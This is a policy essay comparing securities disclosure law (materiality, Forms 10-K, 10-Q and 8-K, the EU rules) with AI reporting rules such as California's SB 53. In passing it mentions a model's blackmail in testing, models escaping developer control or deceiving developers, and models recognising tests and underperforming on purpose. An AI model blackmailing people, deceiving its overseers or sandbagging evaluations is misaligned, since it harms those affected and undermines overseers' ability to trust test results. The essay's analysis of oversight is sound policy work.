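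In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to two, with two abstentions, for a more modest recommendation, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Under the recommendation, as described in Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would say what they mean by "artificial intelligence," disclose whether the board oversees it, and report AI's material effects on their internal operations and, separately, on their customers. The committee cited figures showing that 60 percent of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, while only 40 percent publish anything about their AI.

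Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, rejected the idea the same day. He said the SEC should resist writing detailed requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business, because existing rules already require companies to report AI's material effects. Caroline Crenshaw, a commissioner who was about to leave the agency, called the recommendation "very helpful."

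Since then the SEC has moved further in Atkins's direction. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, discussed a "materiality overlay," which would let a company leave out immaterial information even where Regulation S-K specifically requires it. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as making materiality to investors the only standard. The law firm expects some final rules in early 2027 and doubts that they will all outlast the current administration.

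Even if the SEC had adopted everything the committee wanted, the public would have learned how companies use AI, but little about what the most capable models can do.

### Choosing a different reader

A legislature could keep the form of the Supreme Court's materiality test but change whose judgment it uses. *TSC* used the judgment of a shareholder deciding how to vote. The decision matters as much as the person, because a fact is important only to someone who might act differently on learning it. Under a public-safety version, a fact about a model might be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable reader would consider it important in deciding how to prevent or prepare for serious harm to the public. The legislature would still have to define that reader.

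One option is to ask what a reasonable member of the public would consider important. Ordinary people bear the risk and never agreed to it, and a jury could apply the test without expert help. But most people cannot tell an alarming result from an important one. The Decoder's headline was about Claude Opus 4's blackmail, whereas Anthropic added stricter safeguards because of concerns about the model's biology capabilities. Members of the public also have few decisions to make with the information. They can stop using a product or vote differently, but neither does much to protect them from an epidemic that somebody else starts.

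An emergency planner, such as the official who decides how much medicine a state keeps in reserve, would ask narrower questions about the kind of attack, the number of casualties and how soon it might come. This would keep reports short and practical. The planner would want the biology result and could ignore the blackmail. But the planner might also ignore the fact that models can recognize when they are being tested, because stockpiling can't guard against it. A rule that missed this fact would be a poor one, because test recognition lowers confidence in every other result in the system card.

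A reasonable regulator would consider it important, because regulators can compare one company's results with another's, ask for further tests and notice when a method has stopped working. But the test would depend on the regulator's powers. A fact could change fewer decisions for a Californian regulator, who cannot halt a release, than for one who can.

Real regulators also work for politicians. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a national security risk. A district court called the government's conduct retaliation, Nolan reports, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. If a capability counted as important whenever current officials wanted to know about it, a developer in a dispute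 like this could face endless demands for information. A standard based on a hypothetical regulator, like the hypothetical shareholder in *TSC*, is safer.

The regulator is the best choice of the three, as long as the law also specifies what the regulator is deciding. Relying on an expert's judgment of importance would not break completely with securities law, since the Court in *Matrixx*, the cold-remedy case, drew on the practice of doctors and drug regulators.

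### What California wrote instead

SB 53 names no reader. It describes an outcome, which it calls a catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

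- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

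With these figures, a developer can resolve many questions that a materiality test would leave open. Blackmailing one engineer is extortion, but it falls far below the threshold of 50 casualties. The definition also excludes Chakravorti's example of workers who slowly lose their skills, since no single incident harms them. Some people will think the threshold is too high, but a developer can at least tell which kinds of harm the state is concerned about.

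The legislature kept the word "material," however. It appears throughout the statute, undefined, and its meaning shifts. In "material risk" it seems to concern how likely the harm must be, and in "materially contribute" how much the model must add to it. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. One type of reportable incident occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Developers also may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk. A court could borrow the *TSC* test for this last use, which is the closest to securities law, but it would first have to decide whose point of view to adopt.

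California's statute uses a computing threshold to determine who must report, but it sets no numerical threshold for a model's capabilities. It defines catastrophic risk and leaves each large developer to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The developer must explain in its framework what thresholds it uses to make that judgment.

### Very large harms and very small chances

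A minimum number of casualties does not specify how likely the harm must be. The *Basic* test, which weighs probability against size, works well for a merger, where the gain is limited and a small enough chance makes it trivial. But an epidemic could be millions of times worse than the smallest event SB 53 covers. Suppose someone had estimated how much three hypothetical facts about a new model add to the chance of a disaster over the next year.

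| Hypothetical fact | Added chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better help with a local chemical attack | 1 in 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Better help with a pandemic pathogen | 1 in 1 million | 20 million | 20 |
| Routine update with no known effect on biology | 1 in 20 million | 20 million | 1 |

Nobody has reason to think the routine update is dangerous, but it still outweighs a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 60 people, because nobody can show that the chance it adds is smaller than one in 20 million. The same is true of support for a new language or a price cut that brings in more users. If developers had to report every fact with an expected death toll above one half, they would have to report nearly everything they did, and officials would face the avalanche of trivial information that Justice Marshall warned about.

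SB 53's figures wouldn't prevent this, since all three events would kill more than 50 people. The law has to rely on the words "foreseeable and material" to prevent it, and developers have little guidance on how to apply them. A minimum probability would be clearer. If the law ignored any chance below one in 10,000, only the chemical attack would be reportable. But that would also exclude the pandemic pathogen, which has by far the highest expected death toll.

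A better rule would require a minimum amount of evidence. The developer would have to report a danger of the worst kind, however unlikely, once it had a specific reason to think the model had changed the odds. A test score well above those of earlier models would count, as would a warning from an outside biologist who had tried the model. The developer would have to report the pathogen in the second row if the estimate was based on a biology test, but not the routine update. This is close to the Court's approach in *Matrixx*.

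A developer that runs no tests has no evidence to report, so this floor would have to come with a duty to test. The EU's AI Act has one, whereas SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

### Standard or threshold

"A specific reason" is still open to interpretation, and two honest managers could disagree about whether they have one. A fixed threshold would avoid this disagreement and be more predictable than any materiality test. A developer can work out before training whether a model will pass 10²⁶ operations, and an official can check the calculation afterwards.

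Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though, and it becomes less reliable as developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing. A threshold that once caught every dangerous model will eventually miss some. A company could also stop training just below it. The EU's threshold is lower, and it allows exceptions. The European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a company with a model above it can argue that its model does not. Computing thresholds are more useful for deciding which companies should report than what they should report.

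A threshold based on capability comes closer to what matters, but somebody has to choose the test and the passing score. Claude Opus 4's 2.5-fold improvement in the bioweapons test was just below the level that called for stricter safeguards under Anthropic's policy, but the company applied them anyway because it could not rule out the danger. Its judgment was more cautious than a strict rule, which would have dismissed the result as too small to matter, like the 4 percent accounting error in the SEC's example.

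It was the company's own judgment, however, and the company could change the policy whenever it liked. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next risk level before reaching the one that Claude Opus 4 later triggered. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released the model without keeping this promise in its original form. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said its current policy set capability thresholds for the next level, though these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had first promised. A policy for a technology this new has to change as people learn more. But a threshold isn't much of a constraint if a developer can revise it as its models approach it, which is a good reason to put the threshold in a regulation.

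A model that recognizes a test may also perform worse than it could, whereas the figure on an invoice stays the same whether or not an auditor is looking at it. The model could then fall below a threshold without anyone at the company having cheated. If that becomes common, a score below the threshold will be weaker evidence each year that a model lacks the capability, and officials will need to know how the developer ran the test and whether the model seemed to recognize it.

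Developers can also game open-ended standards. A developer can argue that any single finding is unimportant, or mention every danger in general terms so that nobody can accuse it of leaving one out. Mowshowitz describes S-1s as mostly repetitive boilerplate in which a few parts still matter, and finding those parts takes patience.

The compromise in the SEC staff's accounting bulletin would suit AI better than either extreme. A regulator could publish a list of tests and the scores that automatically require a report. Developers would also have to report anything else that a reasonable regulator would probably act on, and record their reasons for not reporting a result that fell just short. Developers would be less certain about what they had to report, but they would also find it harder to avoid reporting by aiming for a score slightly below the threshold.

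The list would need frequent revision. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new statute. By January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can adopt them.

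## Reports on a fixed calendar

Once legislators have decided which facts are important, they have to decide when a company must report them. The simplest answer is a fixed schedule. American issuers report four times a year, and California has set a similar interval for its largest AI developers, although it lets them choose another.

### What companies file, and when

In its annual report, Form 10-K, a company describes its business, main risks and legal disputes. Managers explain the year's results in a part called management's discussion and analysis, and an independent accountant audits the financial statements. The largest companies must file within 60 days of the end of their financial year, and smaller ones have 75 or 90 days.

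The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is shorter than the annual report. The current deadline is 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending mainly on the company's size, according to the SEC's proposed rule *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The company includes financial statements, another management discussion, legal proceedings and any material changes to its risk factors. An accountant reviews the financial statements but does not audit them, which means the accountant reports only whether he or she knows of any changes they need and gives no opinion on whether they are fairly presented.

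A 10-Q is therefore partly an update. A company that described a risk in its 10-K doesn't have to describe it again three months later unless something material has changed. This rule keeps the quarterly report manageable, and it would suit a developer whose full account of a model's dangers is a hundred pages long.

### What a fixed date adds

Reports are easier to use when companies publish them on a fixed calendar. Two companies with the same financial year report on the same three months, under the same accounting rules. If one chipmaker's sales fell in the spring while its rival's rose, the cause probably wasn't an industry-wide slump.

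A fixed calendar also keeps managers from choosing when to report. After a bad quarter, a manager would often prefer to wait and publish the results alongside good news. But the deadline is the same however the quarter went, and investors notice if the report is late.

Every company has to file on a schedule, so outsiders learn nothing from the mere fact that one has filed. When a company files an unscheduled report, people start guessing what is wrong before they have read it. This matters for AI because the existence of a dangerous ability can itself be sensitive. If a developer wrote to the government only when a model alarmed its staff, anyone who heard about the letter would know that a model had alarmed them, even without reading it. Reporting every three months avoids this because the developer writes whether or not its staff are alarmed.

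However, much of the information in a 10-Q is already public when the report is filed. Larger companies publish an earnings release with about 92 percent of their quarterly and annual reports, and smaller ones with 56 percent. The SEC cites a 2009 study by Edward Xuejun Li and K. Ramesh, who found that share prices responded to quarterly reports only when no earnings announcement had come first. Managers tend to write more optimistically in earnings releases than in the filings, but the later filing probably still has some effect on the release, because managers know that readers will soon be able to check it against statements an accountant has reviewed.

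### From yearly reports to quarterly ones

Companies have filed annual reports on Form 10-K since 1935, but the SEC didn't settle on a schedule for interim reports until 1970. It required some companies to report their sales every quarter from 1946 to 1953. In 1955 it introduced a semiannual report, Form 9-K, that contained little more than a few lines from the income statement. A review led by Commissioner Francis Wheat concluded in 1969 that a regular quarterly report would be more useful than the irregular event reports companies were then filing. The SEC replaced the 9-K with the quarterly 10-Q the next year and has kept that interval since.

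The EU and the UK went back to semiannual reports in the 2010s, and Japan did so in 2024. Semiannual reporting is only the minimum, and about half of European public companies still report quarterly to satisfy investors, according to *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S* (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, 2026).

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed giving American companies the same choice. A company of any size that now files 10-Qs could tick a box on the cover of its 10-K and file one semiannual report, Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones. It would have to keep that choice for the whole financial year. The new form would have much the same contents as a 10-Q and the same deadline of 40 or 45 days, and an accountant would still review the figures.

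Switching to half-yearly reports could delay some information by months. Under the current rules, a large company whose financial year ends in December reports its July sales by about November 9, as part of its third-quarter figures. If it switched, July would fall in the second half of the year, which has no report of its own, and investors might have to wait for the 10-K around March 1. The company would still have to file a Form 8-K if one of the events on the SEC's list occurred in the meantime.

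### The argument over Form 10-S

The first argument for the change is cost. The SEC estimates that a company spends $330,000 a year on three 10-Qs and would spend $132,000 on one 10-S, a saving of $198,000. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the SEC assumes about 20 percent of eligible companies would switch. That would be about 1,195 companies, saving about $237 million a year in total.

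These averages may not describe a typical company. In Nasdaq's 2019 survey of its listed companies, quarterly reporting cost an average of $334,698 a quarter but a median of only $75,000, so a few very high answers must have raised the average. The saving would be negligible for a frontier developer such as Anthropic, which takes in $198,000 of revenue about every minute and a half at its third-quarter rate.

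Supporters also say that managers would have more time to run their companies, and that more companies might go public. The number listed on American exchanges has fallen from about 7,800 in 1997 to 4,700, a decline that the SEC's chairman wants to reverse. Quarterly accounts can also matter little to shareholders. Those of a biotechnology company with no sales, for example, may care mostly about its clinical trials. And investors now have sources of information that were weaker or missing in 1970. Companies must report more kinds of events on Form 8-K, and Regulation FD, adopted in 2000, bars them from telling important news to some investors before others.

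*SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned that semiannual filings would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* adds that lenders would still demand and receive up-to-date figures, so shareholders could know less than the company's bank.

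Research cited by the SEC supports the concern about gaps between reports. Robert Stoumbos found in 2023 that some investors' information advantage over others grows steadily after an earnings announcement and falls at the next one. Between announcements, a fund that can afford satellite images of retailers can learn about their business while a small investor waits for the accounts.

The most serious objection to letting companies choose how often they report comes from the SEC's own economic analysis. A company's figures help investors value other companies and help rivals decide where to invest, but the company has no reason to count those benefits when it chooses its schedule, so it may report less often than would be best for the market. Different schedules also make companies harder to compare, and a company that chooses quarterly reports cannot easily convince investors that it won't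 switch later.

In November four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of semiannual reporting and understated its harms. The comment period had closed on July 6, but on November 23 A&O Shearman still described the plan as a proposal and, based on the SEC's agenda, expected final rules in early 2027. At the start of December 2026, American companies still had to report every quarter.

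### What happened when companies reported more often

Critics worry most that quarterly reports make managers short-sighted. A new factory adds costs at once and may not bring in sales for years, so a manager who has to show a profit in 90 days may put off building it. In a 2005 survey of 400 executives by John Graham and colleagues, 78 percent said they would give up some long-term value to smooth their earnings.

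Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, looked for the effect in American companies that moved from annual to semiannual and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how investment changed at companies that began reporting more often, then subtracted the change over the same period at companies that did not. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a recession.

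Investment at the companies that reported more often fell by an amount equal to 1.7 percent of total assets, or 22 percent of investment, according to the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank. A company with $1 billion in assets would cut its yearly investment from about $77 million to $60 million. Such a cut could benefit shareholders if managers had been wasting money, but the researchers found no improvement in performance or efficiency to suggest that. They concluded that the decline was most consistent with short-sighted management.

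Investors seem to have gained from the same change. A 2012 study by Renhui Fu, Arthur Kraft and Huai Zhang used hand-collected data on how often American companies reported between 1951 and 1973. It measured information asymmetry partly by the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. Companies that reported more often had lower information asymmetry and a lower cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding the shares. The SEC notes that the results were similar among companies that had been forced to change how often they reported.

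Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, found that the frequency of reports had no material effect on investment. While the requirement was in force, more analysts followed the companies, and analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate. Fewer than 10 percent of companies stopped reporting quarterly soon after it ended. In Austria, too, only a few companies gave up quarterly reports when the requirement ended, though most left out the notes to the accounts.

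The American and British findings on investment conflict less than they appear to, because the reports contained different information. British companies had to describe important events and their general financial position, but Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2021) found in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* that many gave no sales or earnings figures. Without those figures, a report could not show that a manager had missed an earnings target. The American reports of 1955 were short but included net income.

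Technology also changed in the fifty years between the two cases. In the 1950s an interim report might have been the only fresh news about a company for months, so an additional one would have informed investors more and put more pressure on managers than in Britain in 2007, when investors had many other sources. The SEC warns against drawing firm conclusions from either case, since American markets have changed enormously and the British rules were much looser than its own.

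An experiment can isolate the effect of reporting frequency, though only in artificial conditions. In *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, participants acting as managers made investment decisions under different reporting schedules. Frequent reporting made them slightly more short-sighted and did not stop them from overinvesting. Letting them announce nonbinding investment plans reduced overinvestment, but only among those who reported infrequently.

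More frequent reports probably inform readers better, but they also seem to distort managers' decisions when they include a figure that people will use to judge those managers. A description of what has changed carries less of that risk than a figure such as a model's score on a dangerous-capability test.

### Calendars for AI developers

California's SB 53 uses the same interval as Form 10-Q. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES page where developers file.

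That alternative loses much of the benefit of a fixed calendar. An issuer under the SEC's proposal would choose between two intervals, make its choice public and keep to it for a year. A Californian developer can propose any interval it considers reasonable, and the provision does not define "reasonable". If one developer reports in March and another in May, officials will be comparing models from different moments in a fast-moving field. The developer saves staff time by reporting less often, while the public bears the harm from out-of-date information. The SEC identified the same problem in its own proposal, but the possible harm here is much larger.

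The word "any" creates another gap. The provision requires summaries of assessments but doesn't say how many a developer must carry out each quarter, so a developer that made none might have nothing to send. That would be awkward, because SB 53 also requires the developer's published safety framework to describe how it manages the risks of internal use. But a clearer rule would require an assessment each quarter, or at least a signed statement that nothing had changed since the last one.

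In September 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a stricter calendar, with quarterly reports from companies that were training models with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The department would then have sent each company questions on subjects such as its security and safety test results, and given it 30 days to answer. The proposal relied on an executive order from President Biden, and the department had not adopted a final rule when President Trump revoked that order.

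The department would have learned of a model before it existed, because it would have asked about future training runs. Forms 10-K and 10-Q mostly describe a period that has ended. That is usually enough for an investor, but an official who wants to prepare for a new capability needs some warning.

The EU's Code of Practice uses a longer interval. A company that signs it agrees to update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months and to reassess its overall safety framework at least once a year. It can skip a model update if the model's capabilities and uses haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. These exceptions avoid unnecessary work, but they weaken the calendar because officials who receive no update have to work out whether the company used an exception or forgot.

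Anthropic has also set itself a schedule. In February 2026 it published the first in a series of risk reports on the company as a whole. It said in that *Risk Report* (2026) that it expected to publish one every three to six months. The report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and discusses each under much the same headings, including the safeguards in place and any changes to them since the previous report. If Anthropic keeps those headings, readers will be able to compare one report with the next, as they can with a company's 10-Qs.

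Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February, partly because it thought its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to do all the work involved. By October it was telling investors that its models were doing more and more of its research. Both statements can be true, but anyone relying on the February rating would want to know whether it still held.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

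METR, a research organization that tests AI models, provides a way to estimate how much can change between reports. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to complete it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the longest horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a reporting interval of *T* days. A quarter is about 91 days, so at METR's doubling time of 89 days the factor is 2^(91/89), or roughly two. Later estimates suggest slower growth. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months. The UK AI Security Institute found almost the same doubling time for METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

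| Interval between reports | Growth if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| One year | 17 times | 8 times |

Suppose an annual report gives the best model's horizon as one hour. By the next report, the best model would have a horizon of about 17 hours at the faster rate, or eight at the slower one. If a company's sales grow 10 percent a year, they grow only about 2.4 percent a quarter, so quarterly reports keep its investors fairly well informed. Quarterly reports on AI could leave officials with figures for a model with half as long a horizon as the newest one.

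The delay before filing makes this worse. If developers had 40 days to report, as large issuers do, a quarterly figure would be 131 days old by the time the next one replaced it. The horizon would have grown by a factor of 2.8 at the faster rate and 2.1 at the slower. By the same formula, a regulator who wanted to keep growth between reports below 50 percent would need reports about every 52 days at the faster rate, or every 71 at the slower.

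These figures are rough. The 89-day estimate predates a March 2026 correction to METR's method, which lowered some recent measurements by up to 20 percent. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A regulator who received the same result every quarter would learn very little from the later reports, so more frequent reports are useful only if the test can still measure progress.

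A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, since a model may become much better at long programming tasks while its ability to help with a biological weapon hardly changes. And progress at a single developer comes in jumps. If the developer neither trains nor releases a new model for five months, a five-month-old report on its capabilities may still be accurate, but a report from last week can be badly out of date if a new model finished training yesterday. A fixed calendar can only limit how long officials go without hearing about the new model, so for anything urgent they need a separate rule requiring developers to report the event itself.

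### Planning work around the report

A fixed date also lets developers delay disclosure by choosing when to test. Suppose quarterly reports cover the period up to March 31 and a developer suspects that its new model is unusually good at biology. If it tests the model on March 25, it must include the result in the spring report. If it waits a week, until April 1, it can put the result in the summer report, three months later.

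Shorter reporting intervals would give developers more chances to delay a test past a cutoff, but each delay would keep the result out of the reports for less time. Under an annual calendar, delaying a test by a week at the end of December could keep its result out for another year. So the risk of delayed tests is not a good argument for reporting less often.

Training would be harder to reschedule than testing. A frontier developer that left its computers idle for two weeks would lose money and might fall behind a rival, and would gain only a later report to a state office that cannot stop a release. The incentive to delay reporting a high score would be stronger if the score automatically brought tighter safeguards or a delayed release. A developer might then postpone the test, or run it on time but give the model fewer attempts and weaker tools.

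The Cato Institute describes how the shoe company Caleres once met its quarterly earnings forecast partly by setting aside less money for inventory losses and assuming an unrealistically high return on its pension fund. These changes raised its reported earnings without the company having to sell more shoes. A developer has similar freedom in choosing test conditions, so the report should include them along with the score.

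Frequent reporting could also change which tests developers run, and this may be the closer parallel to what Kraft and colleagues found. Developers can run an automated set of questions quickly and get a new score each quarter. A trial that measures whether a model helps people plan an attack can take months and may produce no results by the first deadline. If officials judge developers mainly by the quarterly figures, safety teams may spend less time on the slower study, even when they would learn more from it.

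AI developers could divide their reporting as companies do for investors, with a full assessment once a year, on the same deadline for everyone, and a report of material changes every quarter. The quarterly update would list every large training run and dangerous-capability test that the developer had begun, finished or postponed, and those it planned for the next six months. Developers could then report slow studies as work in progress instead of scoring them prematurely. A developer could still move a test from March to April, but it would have to record the postponement in the spring report.

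## Reports triggered by events

An American company usually has four business days to publicly disclose an event on the SEC's list for Form 8-K. Besides the contracts and departures mentioned earlier, the list includes bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the correction of flawed accounts, according to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Business Beats Basics* (2024), a handbook for reporters. AI laws also set such deadlines, but most start when something has gone wrong, and few start when a developer learns that a model has become dangerous.

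### How Form 8-K works

The four-business-day deadline for Form 8-K is counted from the business day after the event. According to a table in WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2017), a company that goes bankrupt on a Monday must report by that Friday, and one that does so on a Friday has until the following Thursday. When the SEC rewrote the form in 2004, it first proposed a deadline of two business days. Commenters thought this was too short for the analysis some items needed, according to Cooley's *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules*, and the SEC settled on four. It also gave companies a limited safe harbor for failing to file certain reports.

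Some items on the list require no judgment. Bankruptcy petitions and auditors' resignation letters are dated, so anyone can compare those dates with the date of the company's report, which makes the deadline easy to enforce. But companies also file some reports nobody needs, because they must announce a director who retires at 75 as well as one who resigns in protest.

Other items depend on the company's judgment. A company reports a new contract only if the contract is material and outside its ordinary business. If a factory has lost much of its value, the company reports this once its board or officers conclude that they must record a material loss. The trigger, meaning the fact or decision from which the reporting deadline is counted, is then that conclusion, and outsiders may never learn when it was reached.

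### A clock that starts with a finding

The SEC relied on the company's judgment again in July 2023, when it voted 3–2 to add Item 1.05, which covers cyberattacks and other security breaches. A company must report a material incident within four business days. The deadline runs from the day the company decides the incident is material, not the day it discovers the breach, as Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay."

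Suppose a company finds intruders in its network on Monday, March 2, 2026. Its engineers need several days to learn what the intruders copied, and on Thursday, March 12, its lawyers conclude that the theft is material. The report is due on Wednesday, March 18, sixteen days after the discovery. If the deadline were counted from the discovery instead, the report would have been due on March 6, before the company knew what the intruders had copied.

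A company could abuse this by putting off its decision, so the SEC tried to limit the delay. According to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*, a company may not use an ongoing investigation as a reason to delay its report. The SEC also gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing the meeting of the board committee that has to decide. According to JD Supra, if some required facts are missing when the company files, it must add them within four business days of learning them. There is also a narrow exception for national security.

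Item 1.05 took effect in December 2023, and companies soon used it to report incidents they did not consider material. Microsoft discovered on January 12, 2024 that a group backed by the Russian state had got into the email of some of its senior leaders. It filed a week later, saying that the attack had not materially affected its operations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report that month. A cautious lawyer would probably approve of both filings, because filing early does little harm and avoids questions about delay. But investors could no longer assume that a company filing under Item 1.05 thought it had a serious problem.

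On May 21, 2024, the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings responded by urging companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents, as Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity* reports. Companies could report other incidents under Item 8.01, the voluntary category.

The law firm Paul Hastings counted about 75 incident filings by 48 companies in roughly the first year of the rule, and fewer than a tenth of the filings described a material impact. Those 48 companies are less than 1 percent of the 6,000 or so that file quarterly reports. The small number is weak evidence about compliance, because nobody knows how many other companies had a material breach and persuaded themselves that it wasn't material.

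In November 2023, a ransomware group called AlphV said it had broken into MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders, and complained to the SEC that the company had not reported the breach under Item 1.05. MeridianLink did not have to file such reports until December, but the complaint still put pressure on it. Ransomware groups benefit from anything that makes it harder for a victim to stay silent. In June 2024, the SEC's staff slightly reduced the incentive to use the rule this way. They explained that a company that pays a ransom and recovers its data must still decide whether the incident was material, and report it if it was.

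Banking associations cited this kind of extortion when they asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the item. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) contains letters from a Texas bank, the National Association of Manufacturers, and a group that includes Consumer Reports. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (July 2026) describes four proposals, none of which is repeal of the item. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that the review of Regulation S-K has produced suggestions for shortening companies' annual descriptions of their cybersecurity policies, which are separate from incident reports.

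A listed AI developer such as Anthropic would have to file a report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K if thieves stole a valuable model from its servers. It would probably not have to report under that item if its model broke into somebody else's network, because an incident, as the SEC defines it, must endanger the company's own systems or data. No item on Form 8-K covers the discovery that a model has a dangerous ability.

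### Europe's duty to publish as soon as possible

The EU uses a general standard instead of a list of events. A listed company must publish inside information as soon as possible unless it meets the conditions for delay. Inside information is precise, non-public information likely to affect the company's share price. This standard covers events that a list would miss, but the company must also decide when a developing plan has become precise.

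That question reached the EU's Court of Justice in a case about a chief executive's resignation. In the spring of 2005, Jürgen Schrempp, who ran the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, began considering leaving before his contract expired. He discussed it with the chairman of the supervisory board on May 17, and other insiders heard about it over the following weeks. A committee agreed on July 27 to recommend his departure. The supervisory board approved it the next day, the company announced it, and the share price jumped. Markus Geltl, an investor who had sold his shares earlier, argued that the company should have disclosed the plan sooner.

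In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a step toward an event can itself be inside information. The conversation on May 17 could therefore count, even though the board had not yet made a decision. The Court also held that information about a future event is precise enough if there is a realistic prospect that the event will happen, even if the probability is not high.

The Court refused to lower that bar for events that would greatly affect the share price. Under the American test in *Basic*, the merger case, by contrast, a large enough effect can make up for a small chance. An AI law that copied the European rule would not cover a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, because that is hardly a realistic prospect. It might still cover the test result that revealed the chance, since the test has already happened and could count as a step.

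European companies disliked having to examine every step in a negotiation and either publish it or justify a postponement. The Listing Act, a package of EU reforms adopted in 2024, removed this requirement from June 5, 2026. In a process with several stages, a company now has to publish only the final event. It must keep the earlier steps confidential and publish if they leak. Insiders who know about those steps still may not trade. Under this rule, DaimlerChrysler could presumably have waited for the supervisory board's vote on July 28.

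### When a training run becomes news

A training run also happens in stages. It can last months, during which the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and tests some of them. Suppose that in April a quick automated test shows that the latest checkpoint is much better than earlier ones at planning work with pathogens. A slower trial with human volunteers confirms this in May, the developer's safety committee moves the model to a higher risk level in June, and the developer releases it in July.

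Under *Geltl*, the developer might have to report in April, because the test result is a definite fact and makes the later steps a realistic prospect. Under the Listing Act, it could wait at least until June, and possibly until July if the final event is the release.

The later date makes sense for a resignation. Schrempp could have changed his mind in June, and a May announcement would then have misled investors. Investors lose little by waiting as long as insiders don't trade. A checkpoint is different because it already has whatever ability the test found, so the danger doesn't depend on the committee's vote. Somebody who steals it in April can use it immediately, and the company's own staff may be using it too.

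Many early results will be wrong. An automated test may contain questions that the model saw in training, or reward fluent answers that would fail in a laboratory. A public announcement in April could cause alarm that a trial in May shows to be unfounded. This is a good reason to send the early result to a regulator, marked as unconfirmed, and to publish it once somebody has checked it.

In an October 2024 TIME article, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that a developer tell the public about a major new capability when it first observes the capability, using its own safety plan to judge what counts as major. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, had supported SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, while Ball, a policy researcher, had opposed it. Their agreement suggests that a narrow duty to announce capabilities can appeal to people who disagree about heavier regulation.

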